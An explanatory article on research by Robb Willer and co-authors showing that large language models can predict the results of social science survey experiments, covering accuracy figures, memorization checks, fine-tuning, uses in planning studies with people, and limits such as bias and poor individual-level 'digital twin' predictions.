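# Robb Willer and co-authors on what follows from language models predicting experiments: uses in science, limits and misuse

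## How the predictions are made and how accurate they are

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, that learns from very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. For some years social scientists have had such models fill in surveys as if they were people, which is called "silicon sampling" or using "synthetic respondents". To go further and predict an experiment, a researcher gives the model the experiment's materials and infers from its answers what would happen if real people took part. An accurate method would make research cheaper, but it would also help anyone who wanted to choose the most effective of several lies.

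Robb Willer is a sociologist at Stanford University who studies political attitudes and how they change. He co-authored *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which showed in experiments with 4,829 participants that messages written by an LLM can shift people's political attitudes.

Willer, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and Isaias Ghezae wrote two versions of their work on predicting experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* appeared as a working paper in August 2024. Nature published a heavily revised version in July 2026, with Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, as lead author. Claims in either version belong to all four authors, but the August 2024 thread on X presenting the working paper is Willer's alone. Where the versions differ, the Nature article gives the authors'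 current position.

### From prompt to predicted effect

The language models predict the results of randomized survey experiments. Suppose a city wants to know whether a short text about road deaths raises support for lower speed limits. A polling firm recruits 1,000 adults and randomly assigns 500 to read the text and 500 to read one of the same length about gardening. Everyone then rates a lower limit on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). If the first group averages 4.6 and the second 4.2, the treatment effect is 0.4 points. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in everything else, so the difference comes from the text, apart from sampling noise of about 0.1 points if the answers have a typical spread.

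To predict that effect without the 1,000 adults, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They collect the original study materials: the texts that participants read, and the questions with their answer scales.
2. They open a prompt with a demographic profile of one imagined American, with traits such as age, race and political party.
3. They add the stimulus from one condition, here either the road-deaths text or the gardening text.
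4. They add the outcome question and ask the model how this person would answer.
5. They repeat this over many profiles and many prompts, and average the answers within each condition.
6. They subtract the average in the comparison condition from the average in the treatment condition.

The result is the predicted effect. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, use a notation that makes the logic compact. Write F(P, c, o) for the model's answer on behalf of a person with profile P, in condition c, to outcome question o. The predicted effect of condition 1 against condition 0 is then

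mean of F(P, 1, o) − mean of F(P, 0, o),

with both means running over the profiles.

If the model puts everybody's support for speed limits a full point too high, the error is in both averages and the subtraction removes it. So a model can imitate a survey poorly and still predict an experiment fairly well. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center test, synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. These errors in the level of opinion don't show that predicted effects are wrong, but they can make them wrong. If nearly every simulated participant is already at the top of the scale, a treatment has no room to push them higher.

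### The archive of 70 experiments

To check the method, the authors built an archive of 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had filed their plans before collecting data, which limited their freedom to search afterwards for an analysis that gave a striking result. This makes the measured effects a fairer standard for judging the predictions. The total stayed at 70 between versions of the paper, but the counts within the archive and some of the claims changed.

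| | Working paper, 2024 | Nature, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| GPT-4 against human forecasters | equal or better | similar to pooled forecasts |
| Extra archive of megastudies | 9 studies, 346 effects | 15 studies, 606 effects |

In the Nature version, the average experiment has about 1,700 participants and yields six or seven effects. That version adds a survey of 460 social scientists on how they might use such predictions and what worries them.

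The detailed coefficients come from the working paper. In the abstract of the Nature article, Willer and co-authors call the correlation strong but give no figure. In 2024 the correlation between predicted and measured effects was r = 0.85, which is high for a method that involves no participants. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line rule can recover from the other, here about 72%.

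The correlation r does not measure whether predicted effects are the right size. If three versions of the speed-limit text had true effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points and a model predicted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although every prediction was double the true effect. GPT-4's errors were somewhat similar. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in his account of the Nature article that the predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones.

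A single correlation across several hundred effects also reflects two skills, distinguishing experiments with strong treatments from those with weak ones and ranking the treatments within an experiment. A model can get a high correlation by doing the first well, even if it does the second less well. Correlations were indeed lower in the megastudies, large experiments that each test many treatments against the same outcome, though megastudies may be harder to predict for other reasons too.

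The working paper also gives a correlation of 0.91, which is adjusted for sampling noise in the measured effects. The unadjusted figure, 0.85, is the correlation with the results researchers actually obtained. Each measured effect is the true effect plus noise that the model cannot predict, so even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the measured ones at less than 1. The standard correction estimates what share of the variance in the measured effects is real and divides the correlation by the square root of that share. By that formula, going from 0.85 to 0.91 implies that about 87% of the variance was real and 13% was noise. The adjusted figure therefore estimates how well GPT-4's predictions would have correlated with the results of experiments of unlimited size.

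A cruder measure is whether the model predicts the direction of a difference correctly. Among contrasts where the human data showed a statistically significant difference (one not easily explained by chance), it did so 90% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is towards the good end of what others have found. Kolluri and colleagues put the share of wrong directions in earlier work at between 10% and 32%. The 90% figure doesn't cover contrasts with no significant difference, and a researcher planning an experiment doesn't know in advance which kind hers will be.

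### Against human forecasters

The researchers also asked 2,659 laypeople to forecast the results. Their forecasts reached a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4. In the working paper, the researchers wrote that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters, but in Nature they claimed only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Pooled forecasts are a fairly demanding comparison, since averaging over many people cancels a good part of their individual mistakes.

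Averaging the model's predictions with the people's gave 0.88, higher than either alone, and Bickley reports that combining them still helped in the Nature version. The two sources must therefore have made partly different mistakes. GPT-4 was not just reproducing lay intuition, and the people knew things that its predictions did not reflect.

For a working scientist, the comparison with experts perhaps matters more than the one with laypeople. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared GPT-4 with 119 human experts on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, nearly the same as the 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, scored 0.07. The exact values deserve little weight because they come from one experiment, but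 the wide gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that the ability was quite new in 2023 and depends heavily on the model used.

### Could the model have memorized the results?

GPT-4's training data may well have included journal articles, so the model might simply have reproduced their results. The authors tested this by splitting the archive according to whether a study had come out before the training data ended. If recall explained the accuracy, GPT-4 should have predicted the published studies more accurately. In the working paper, however, the correlation was 0.74 for published studies and 0.90 for unpublished ones. In Nature, the authors again report high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted publicly by the cutoff date. Excluding posted studies matters because researchers often put a manuscript or dataset online long before a journal publishes the paper.

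This is strong evidence against plain recall. But the two groups of studies may differ in other ways, so the numbers don't show that GPT-4 does better on what it hasn't seen. Journals might prefer surprising findings, for instance, which are harder to predict. The test also doesn't rule out that GPT-4 relies on similarities to past experiments. A model whose training data included hundreds of experiments on how to word a political message can predict a new one correctly because it resembles them, but this isn't reliable for a treatment with no precedent.

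*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs still match people's moral judgments when familiar scenarios are reworded. The researchers slightly changed the wording of 30 scenarios from earlier research and compared people's ratings with those of LLMs. The ratings became significantly less similar, by an amount that varied between models. The study compared ratings of single scenarios, whereas Willer and his co-authors looked at differences between conditions, so the two results can both be true. But a good match on familiar material may well make a model look more accurate than it is, and Schröder and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to check the match for their own particular experiment.

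Two further tests, both summarized in *The AI interviewer*, a 2026 paper on LLMs that conduct interviews, cover other kinds of experiment. Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of participants. They recovered 76% of the main effects (the average effect of a treatment) but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when the road-deaths text persuades only people without a car. Chen and colleagues predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics, which measure behaviour outside the survey setting, and were right about 78% of the time. Neither percentage is comparable with a correlation of 0.85. The weak result on interactions suggests that the method is better at predicting whether a message works than the conditions under which it does.

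### Newer and fine-tuned models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. For the Nature version, the authors repeated their predictions with prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and the correlations remained high. Using open-weight models also matters for reproducibility because, as Bickley points out, a company can change or retire a proprietary model without notice, and then nobody can repeat the study. A smaller version of this problem affects the working paper's public demo, which runs on GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 to keep hosting costs down, so the correlation of 0.85 doesn't automatically apply to its predictions.

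The other way to improve predictions is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Kolluri and colleagues assembled SocSci210 for this purpose, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American social science experiments. They trained two small open-weight models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, for their distribution to match the human one, so zero is a perfect match.

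The better of the two, Qwen2.5-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, began at 0.205, no better than spreading answers evenly over the scale (0.203). Fine-tuning brought it to 0.151, a 26% improvement. (Kolluri and colleagues report 36% in the abstract of the conference version, but the two scores work out to 26%.) GPT-4o, a later and much better-known OpenAI model, scored 0.174, so the fine-tuned model came 13% closer to the human answers. Because of random variation in the human data, the best score one could reasonably expect is about 0.125. The fine-tuned model's score is nearly halfway between GPT-4o's and that limit.

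The fine-tuning study measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual responses, not the accuracy of predicted treatment effects, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuned models would beat a correlation of 0.85. If a model predicts support for speed limits one point too low in both conditions, training that raises both predictions by a point greatly improves the Wasserstein distance. But the predicted effect, which is the difference between the two conditions, stays the same. The researchers suspect that LLMs are better at judging how a treatment moves people than where people start. If so, much of the gain from fine-tuning may come from correcting errors that cancel out when the effect is calculated.

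Fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on individual people's answers from 72.9% to 69.5%, because a model that reproduces the full spread of human opinion will often be further off for any one person than a model that always guesses near the middle. A different training method, which rewarded telling one person's answer from another's, raised accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distributions less. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, also do not yet reproduce those people's views. Predicting a treatment effect requires only averages, so errors about individuals matter less here.

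Predictions improved most when the model had already trained on part of the same experiment. After training on three quarters of the conditions, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small LLaMA3-8B model came 71% closer to the human answers in the remaining quarter, about as close as a second sample of people would have come. Kolluri and colleagues also varied how many of an experiment's participants the model learned from, and found that the benefit levelled off at around 10%.

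## Using predictions to plan experiments with people

Willer and his co-authors recommend using the predictions mainly to plan experiments with people. They propose that researchers use them to run cheap pilots, choose hypotheses or treatments, set sample sizes, form prior expectations and identify published effects that need replication. They also suggest simulating some studies that would be too harmful or too urgent to run on people. For the Nature version, they used their archives to test three of these uses: pilots, selection and replication.

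Their survey of 460 social scientists helps identify which uses need testing. It isn't evidence that any of these uses work, because researchers can be keen on simulated pilots without knowing how accurate they are.

### Correcting the size of the predictions

GPT-4's predicted effects were too large. In the working paper, Willer and his co-authors multiplied every prediction by 0.56, so a predicted effect of 10 percentage points became 5.6, and the typical error fell from 10.9 to 5.3 points. This scaling doesn't change the order of the treatments, so a researcher who only wants to rank messages can skip it.

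An error of 5.3 points is still a lot. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a corrected prediction of 5.6 points leaves about a one in seven chance that the treatment does nothing or backfires. (The real chance is probably a little lower, because some of the 5.3 is sampling noise in the human data.)

The factor of 0.56 comes from American survey experiments and may not work elsewhere. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a 2026 test in which the predictions were too small rather than too large. An A/B test is a randomized experiment that a company runs on its users, such as showing two headlines for the same article and counting the clicks. The researchers took thousands of headline tests from a public archive and had GPT-4o-mini predict how often a typical user would click on each headline. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect in the human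 data, so correcting them meant multiplying by about 2.6. Multiplying by 0.56 instead would have reduced them to about 22% of the real effect.

The two studies used different models, prompts and outcomes, and it isn't clear which of these differences reversed the error. In the headline data, a better multiplier wasn't enough to correct the predictions either. When the researchers fitted a straight-line correction to some of the experiments and tried it on others, the result was 3.8 standard errors away from the human result. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, two machine-learning methods that can also fit curves, came within sampling error of the human result.

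Spotify gives two conditions for carrying a correction over to a new experiment. First, the model's prediction has to capture everything about the treatment that affects how people respond. This fails if, say, a text about road deaths works mainly through a photograph the model isn't given. Second, the relationship between predictions and human responses has to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Past data can give reasons to doubt either condition, but can't prove that both hold for an untested treatment.

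Hewitt told Stanford University (2025) that users need to ask whether their case is close enough to those where researchers have validated the model, and that he didn't think that level of confidence existed yet in most cases. For a text-based survey experiment on Americans, 0.56 is a reasonable starting guess for the factor by which to multiply predicted effects. For a different model or kind of outcome, a researcher should estimate the factor again from experiments whose results she already has. The simplest way is to multiply each predicted effect by the measured one, add up these products, and divide by the sum of the squared predictions.

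### Cheap pilots

A pilot study is a small, cheap trial that researchers run before the main experiment to improve the materials and get a first idea of the effect. A simulated pilot costs very little and can test dozens of versions of a text in an afternoon.

The value of a corrected prediction depends on how many real people it would take to learn as much. In a two-arm pilot with a yes/no outcome near 50%, the standard error of the estimated effect is about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of people per arm. For a standard error of 5.3 points, n has to be about 180. So on the 2024 figures, a corrected prediction is roughly as informative as a pilot with 360 people, as long as the new experiment resembles those in the archive. Adding simulated participants won't make the prediction much more precise, because most of the error comes from the model being wrong about people. A simulated pilot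 also misses some problems that real pilots often catch, such as instructions that people misunderstand or a task so dull that they give up halfway.

Bickley suggests using the forecasts to supplement pilot studies with people, for example by simulating how people with different demographic profiles would respond to several versions of a vaccination message. It seems reasonable to use the simulation to compare the versions, but riskier to use it to compare how the groups respond, because GPT-4 did much worse on interactions than on main effects when Cui and colleagues reran psychology experiments with it.

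The same rerun shows why a simulated pilot is a poor way to find out whether a treatment has any effect. Cui and colleagues report in *Can AI replace human subjects?* that in 71.6% of the cases where the original studies had found no effect, the simulation produced a statistically significant one. Most simulated effects were also too large. A researcher who relied on such pilots would rarely find a reason to drop an ineffective treatment. Statistical significance also means little in a simulation, because anyone can add simulated participants until even a trivial difference is significant.

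Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests them. They argue that simulations without formal guarantees can be good enough for much exploratory work, but that confirmatory work needs statistical methods that bring in human data. Pilots are exploratory, so if a proper experiment follows, a wrong prediction mostly means that researchers waste some time and miss a few good ideas.

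### Choosing which treatments to test

Researchers often have more candidate messages than they can test. Megastudies are the best check on whether an LLM can help them choose, because a high correlation between predicted and actual effects in a megastudy requires the LLM to rank treatments well within a single experiment.

In 2024, GPT-4's predictions reached an adjusted correlation of 0.61 in the survey megastudies but only 0.33 in the field megastudies. If, for example, the true effects of ten messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will typically be about 3.1 points better than the average message. A researcher who picks the message with the highest prediction can expect that advantage multiplied by the correlation, or 1.9 points at 0.61 and 1.0 point at 0.33. Picking at random gains nothing on average, so even the weaker correlation is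 useful. But the message with the highest prediction will often not be the best one, so it makes more sense to drop the messages with the lowest predictions and test the others on people. Spotify likewise recommends using LLM predictions to filter out weak ideas before running experiments.

The alternative to a model is usually a group of experts. Without the adjustment for noise, GPT-4's correlation in the 2024 megastudies was 0.37, against 0.25 for experts. The Nature version, with its 15 megastudies, claims only that the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A model that only matches experts is still useful for planning, since recruiting a panel of experts for every list of candidate messages is slow.

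Researchers can also use people and language models together to forecast results. In a second study, Lippert and colleagues let members of a university subject pool consult a GPT-4 chatbot while forecasting, and the participants' forecasts became significantly more accurate.

The low figure for field experiments matters because policymakers mostly care about behaviour. In a survey experiment, people read a text and answer a question straight away, and the model gets the same text and question. In a field experiment, a reminder about a flu vaccination might reach people while they are at work or looking after children, and researchers then measure whether they turn up at the clinic two weeks later. The model's prompt includes very little about these circumstances.

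Chen and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 78% on 276 field experiments in economics, which can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.33 because it measures something different. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, which puts the number of experiments at 319, GPT-4 had to choose between possible outcomes of each study. That can be fairly easy if a treatment clearly works, whereas ranking the treatments in a megastudy means telling apart reminders whose effects may differ by a point or less. The accuracy was also very uneven, and worse for studies on gender or outside Western countries, so a charity choosing between programmes in rural Kenya should expect less than 78%.

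### Setting the sample size

To decide how many people to recruit, researchers need a guess at the size of the effect. For a two-arm study with a yes/no outcome, a common rule of thumb is

people per arm ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share of people who answer yes and d is the effect, both written as proportions. This many people give the study an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is d.

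Suppose p is near 50% and the model predicts an effect of 10 points. The formula gives 400 people per arm. With the corrected effect of 5.6 points, it gives about 1,280, more than three times as many, because d is squared. If the true effect is 5.6 points and the researcher recruits only 400 people per arm, she has about a 35% chance of getting a significant result.

Even 1,280 people per arm is an optimistic figure, because the formula treats the predicted 5.6 points as certain. If we allow for the typical error of 5.3 points, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction drops from 80% to about 62%. Recruiting more people can raise that chance only so far, because of the one in seven chance that the effect isn't positive. A cautious researcher would instead choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice and plan the sample size around it. If that effect is 3 points,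 she needs about 4,400 people per arm, whatever the model predicts.

Willer and co-authors warn that standardized effect sizes are harder to predict. A standardized effect is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much the answers vary. Researchers use it to compare outcomes on different scales, and many sample-size calculators require it. But LLMs understate how much people's answers vary. Suppose a text raises support for speed limits by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.6. The standardized effect is 0.25. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.8, the model's standardized effect is 0.5, even though it predicted the difference perfectly. A sample size calculated from 0.5 would be a quarter of what the study needs.

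Yes/no outcomes have a similar problem, because Smith found nearly universal opinions in synthetic samples. If the model predicts 95% support when the real figure is near 50%, the formula above gives about 240 people per arm for an effect of 5.6 points, instead of 1,280. In both cases, researchers can fix this by taking the average and the spread from an existing survey of people and using the model only to predict the difference between conditions.

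### Forming a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a researcher believes about an effect before seeing the new data, stated as a probability distribution. Researchers often argue about priors, because two people who start from different beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same data. Willer and co-authors suggest that language models' predictions could supply priors. One advantage of using a corrected prediction is that other people can check how the researcher arrived at it.

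To continue the illustration, the prior is centred on 5.6 points with an error of 5.3. The researcher then runs a pilot with about 140 people per arm, which gives an estimate of 12 points with a standard error of 6. If both errors follow a bell curve, she combines the two by weighting each number by one over its squared error:

(5.6/5.3² + 12/6²) / (1/5.3² + 1/6²) ≈ 8.4.

The combined estimate is 8.4 points, with an error of about 4.0, which is smaller than the error of either source. The prior has pulled the high pilot result down, which is often the right direction, because researchers tend to follow up pilots that went well, and some of those went well by luck. If the researcher centres the prior on the uncorrected prediction of 10 points, the combined estimate is nearly 11.

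The result also depends on how much she trusts the prediction. The error of 5.3 points applies to experiments like those in the archive. For an unfamiliar kind of treatment, she might reasonably assume an error of 10 points, and the combined estimate would then be 10.3, much closer to the pilot's estimate.

The formula assumes that the errors in the prediction and the pilot are independent. A researcher who keeps rewriting the prompt until the prediction looks like the pilot breaks this assumption, because she is counting the pilot twice. She should settle on the model, the prompt and the correction before she sees any human data, and ideally preregister them.

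### Flagging published effects for replication

Replicating an experiment costs about as much as running it the first time, so researchers can replicate only a small share of what journals publish. Willer and co-authors propose using predictions to decide which effects most need replicating. They suggest predicting each effect from the original materials and looking for large gaps between the prediction and the published result. They tested this approach in the Nature version of the paper.

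Because the predictions have an error of 5.3 points, only a very large gap between a predicted and a reported effect is much evidence of a problem. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 12 points with a standard error of 4, and the corrected prediction is 1 point. The combined error of the two numbers is about 6.6 points, so a gap of 11 points or more would occur about one time in ten even if nothing were wrong with the paper. Such a gap can be a reason to move a study up the list for replication, but it is weak grounds for accusing anyone of bad research.

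Checking whether a simulation also gives a significant result would be a much worse method. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects in the 154 psychology experiments, but it also produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that the original studies had not found. If half of all published effects are real, and these rates hold for real and false effects respectively, an effect that passes the simulated test has about a 51.5% chance of being real, compared with 50% before. The rates are only approximate for this purpose, since some of the original findings will have been false and some of the null results will have missed a real effect. Still, they suggest that a successful simulated replication provides almost no evidence that an effect is real.

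GPT-4's lower correlation for published studies may partly reflect flukes among the published effects. A replication flag should pick up those flukes, but the model would also flag results that are surprising and true. For older papers, the model's prediction may match the published result only because the model memorized it. Using a model whose training data ended before the paper came out avoids this.

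The best test of such flags is to compare them with actual replications. In SCORE, a research programme whose main results Nature published in 2026, 865 researchers examined how well findings across the social and behavioural sciences hold up. The programme also tested how well people and machines can forecast which findings will replicate. Willer and his co-authors ran their test on their own archive of preregistered survey experiments with large samples. These are probably more reliable than the average published study, so they include fewer of the weak findings that a flag is supposed to catch. Before a journal or funder uses GPT-4 to choose what to replicate, it would be sensible to run the model on SCORE's findings and see whether it does better than the human forecasters did.

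### Studies that are too harmful or too urgent

Some experiments would be unethical, such as showing thousands of people a convincing lie about a vaccine to measure how many refuse it. Others would take too long. In the first week of an epidemic, health officials have to choose the wording of their advice before anyone can design a study, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Willer and co-authors suggest that simulations could give some guidance in both situations, and that a platform's content moderators could use the same predictions to decide which false posts to deal with first.

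When officials respond to a new disease, the prediction replaces the experiment, at least for a while, so nobody finds out if it is wrong. It is also more likely to be wrong, because a new disease will often be missing from the model's training data and because officials want to change behaviour, for which the adjusted correlation was 0.33. Spotify raises a similar concern about product tests, that simulation offers the most benefit for new treatments, where there is the least reason to trust it.

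Researchers can reduce these problems somewhat. For harmful material, they can check the model against milder versions that an ethics board would approve, or against data from people who came across the material anyway. In an emergency, officials can use the model to discard the worst wordings of their advice, then randomize the rest across the first few thousand people they contact. They have to send the advice in any case, and this lets them start collecting human data within days.

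## Why the authors would not replace human participants

In general, Willer and his co-authors want predictions to support research on people, not replace it, although a simulation may be all that officials have in the first week of an epidemic. In their Nature article, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, they conclude that LLMs can augment experimental methods. Hewitt also told Stanford University that using simulations in place of human experiments could be harmful.

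Willer and his co-authors have several reasons for not replacing human participants with language models. The model may be less accurate for some groups of people. The archive of experiments covers only American samples and treatments that a model can read as text. Companies can change or withdraw closed models. Researchers who rely on predictions may also come to favour questions whose results models predict well. These reasons vary in strength, and other researchers have since produced evidence on most of them.

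### Accuracy for different groups

In the 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects separately for women and men, for Black and white participants, and for Democrats and Republicans. The adjusted correlations were similar within each pair. This is only limited reassurance, because most treatments affected the groups about equally.

If every text in the archive moved Democrats and Republicans by the same amount, a model whose predictions didn't depend on the party in the profile would be equally accurate for both, even if it had learned nothing about how they differ. The real archive wasn't far from this. Only 6.3% of effects differed significantly by gender, 7.2% by ethnicity and 15.4% by party. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold, so only the comparison by party clearly contains many real differences.

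Some real differences probably went unnoticed because the experiments were too small to reveal them. An average experiment had about 1,700 participants, of whom roughly 220 would be Black if the sample mirrored the adult population. With two conditions and a yes/no outcome, the effect would have to differ by about 15 percentage points between Black and white participants for the difference to be statistically significant. If a message moved white participants by 10 points and Black participants by 5, the experiment would usually miss the difference.

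Predicting the differences themselves is a better test, and GPT-4 did this much less well than it predicted overall effects. Similarly, Cui and colleagues recovered fewer than half of the interactions in their rerun of 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, they too argued for using LLMs to complement human participants.

The authors' position now seems a little less reassuring than it was in 2024. Bickley reports that in the Nature version GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, but was more accurate for white and Republican samples. He doesn't say by how much.

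### Average opinions, individual answers and treatment effects

Estimating a population's average opinion, predicting one person's answer, and predicting a treatment effect are different tasks, though critics and supporters of simulated participants often confuse them. A model can fail at the first two and still do the third well. For example, suppose one person would rate lower speed limits 2 after reading about gardening and 3 after reading about road deaths, and another would rate them 5 and 6. If a model predicts 5 and 6 for both people, its estimate of average opinion is 1.5 points too high and it misses the difference between them, but its predicted effect of 1 point is correct.

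Most of the unfavorable findings on synthetic surveys concern average opinion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a September 2026 Pew Research Center test that compared high-quality polls of the public with synthetic surveys of digital twins. The digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* shows how large such errors can be. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer. It tested a system called THESEUS, which came within about 2 points of real polls on two questions pollsters ask constantly: whether people approve of President Trump and which party they would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS was off by as much as 12.8 points. Raising the number of simulated people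 from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if the model itself is wrong.

The errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. Verasight found that the model pulled every group towards an even split. Errors of that kind partly cancel out when groups are combined, so an accurate overall estimate is weak evidence that the estimates for each group are accurate. For example, if a model puts support for a policy at 76% among Democrats instead of 90%, and at 22% among Republicans instead of 10%, its estimate for an even mix of the two is 49%, one point below the true figure.

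Smith's synthetic samples instead exaggerated group differences, but both distortions can happen. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading LLMs answer on behalf of demographic groups and compared the answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, so a single correction for stereotyping would help on some topics and do harm on others. The models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and they were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

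Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than assuming every group gave the survey's average answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody knows that average without surveying people. But anyone who has a survey and wants to know what a small group in it thinks would, on average, do better to use the overall result than to ask an LLM.

Smith found larger errors for Republicans, but this doesn't contradict the advantage for Republican samples reported in the Nature version, because errors in the level of opinion can cancel out in a predicted effect. Both sources suggest lower accuracy for Black Americans.

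In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether a model can predict individual people's answers. The participants were Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and preferences, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, so that it could answer as that person's "twin". They then put the same new questions to 1,784 of these people and to their twins. The 19 preregistered studies covered 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

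| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random guessing, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so 0.748 means missing by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. By this measure, the 500 answers added almost nothing to the 14 demographic facts. They helped the model rank people against each other, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.2. Newer or different models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, did no better overall. On average outcomes, the twins were about as close to the human mean as a survey of ten people would have been.

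An earlier team had reported much better twins, built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. Those twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. The results differ partly because the teams used different measures. The earlier team calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A high correlation across questions is easier to achieve, because almost everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, and a model can learn that pattern without any information about the individual. A social scientist who wants to know who is likely to vote for a candidate needs the correlation across people.

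Comparing the twin study's 0.2 with the 0.85 that Willer and his co-authors found in 2024 would be just as misleading. Their correlation is across several hundred treatment effects and doesn't require the model to distinguish one person from another. The twin study is strong evidence against selling simulations of named individuals, but much weaker evidence against using models to predict the average effect of a message.

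### New treatments, other countries and changing models

Some of Peng and colleagues' results concern treatment effects, and these are less favorable to supporters. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but none in an unpublished version. They also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. The twins' answers generally showed more knowledge and more correct reasoning than people's, so they missed effects that depend on human mistakes.

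The difference between the classic and unpublished versions suggests that the model had partly learned the literature rather than the behaviour. Schröder and colleagues' finding that LLMs match human moral judgments less well when the scenarios are reworded supports this interpretation. The high correlation for unpublished studies in the archive of 70 is evidence against it. But many of those studies may resemble older ones, and the effect of a persuasive message probably depends less on errors of reasoning than the effect of a default does.

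The limit to American samples is serious because the archive has no evidence about other countries. There is reason to expect lower accuracy there, since predictions of field experiments were less accurate outside the West. The limit to text also matters. If a researcher describes a video in words, the model predicts the response to her description, without the speaker's face or tone of voice. Accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. Nicole Meister, another researcher quoted by Stanford University, says that LLMs predict opinions better than preferences when given a few examples of someone's views. Disliking self-driving cars suggests a dislike of other technology, but knowing that someone likes war books doesn't help much in predicting whether they like mysteries.

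Open-weight models largely solve the problem of closed models changing over time. But a repeatable result can still be an artifact of the model chosen. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. Researchers can cheaply run several models and should treat disagreement among them as a warning. Agreement is less informative, since models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake.

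### Illusions of understanding

Even accurate predictions could harm research. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued this in Nature in 2024, and Bickley applies their argument to the work of Willer and his co-authors. Messeri and Crockett worry that AI tools will lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, because people easily mistake having an answer for understanding the reasons behind it. A team whose model correctly ranks fifty messages about road deaths may think it knows what makes such messages work, even though the ranking doesn't show whether fear, sympathy or the statistics persuaded people.

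Messeri and Crockett also argue that researchers may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those an AI tool can handle. Researchers may also treat the tool as neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. Messeri and Crockett fear that science will end up with a narrow range of methods and questions, which is close to the drift that Willer and his co-authors warn about.

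Peng and colleagues' twin study shows how a tool can be biased. The twins rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable, and targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy, than the people they represented did. A company that used twins to find out whether applicants would object to hiring by algorithm would underestimate their objections. Simulating more applicants would make the company more confident in its estimate without correcting it.

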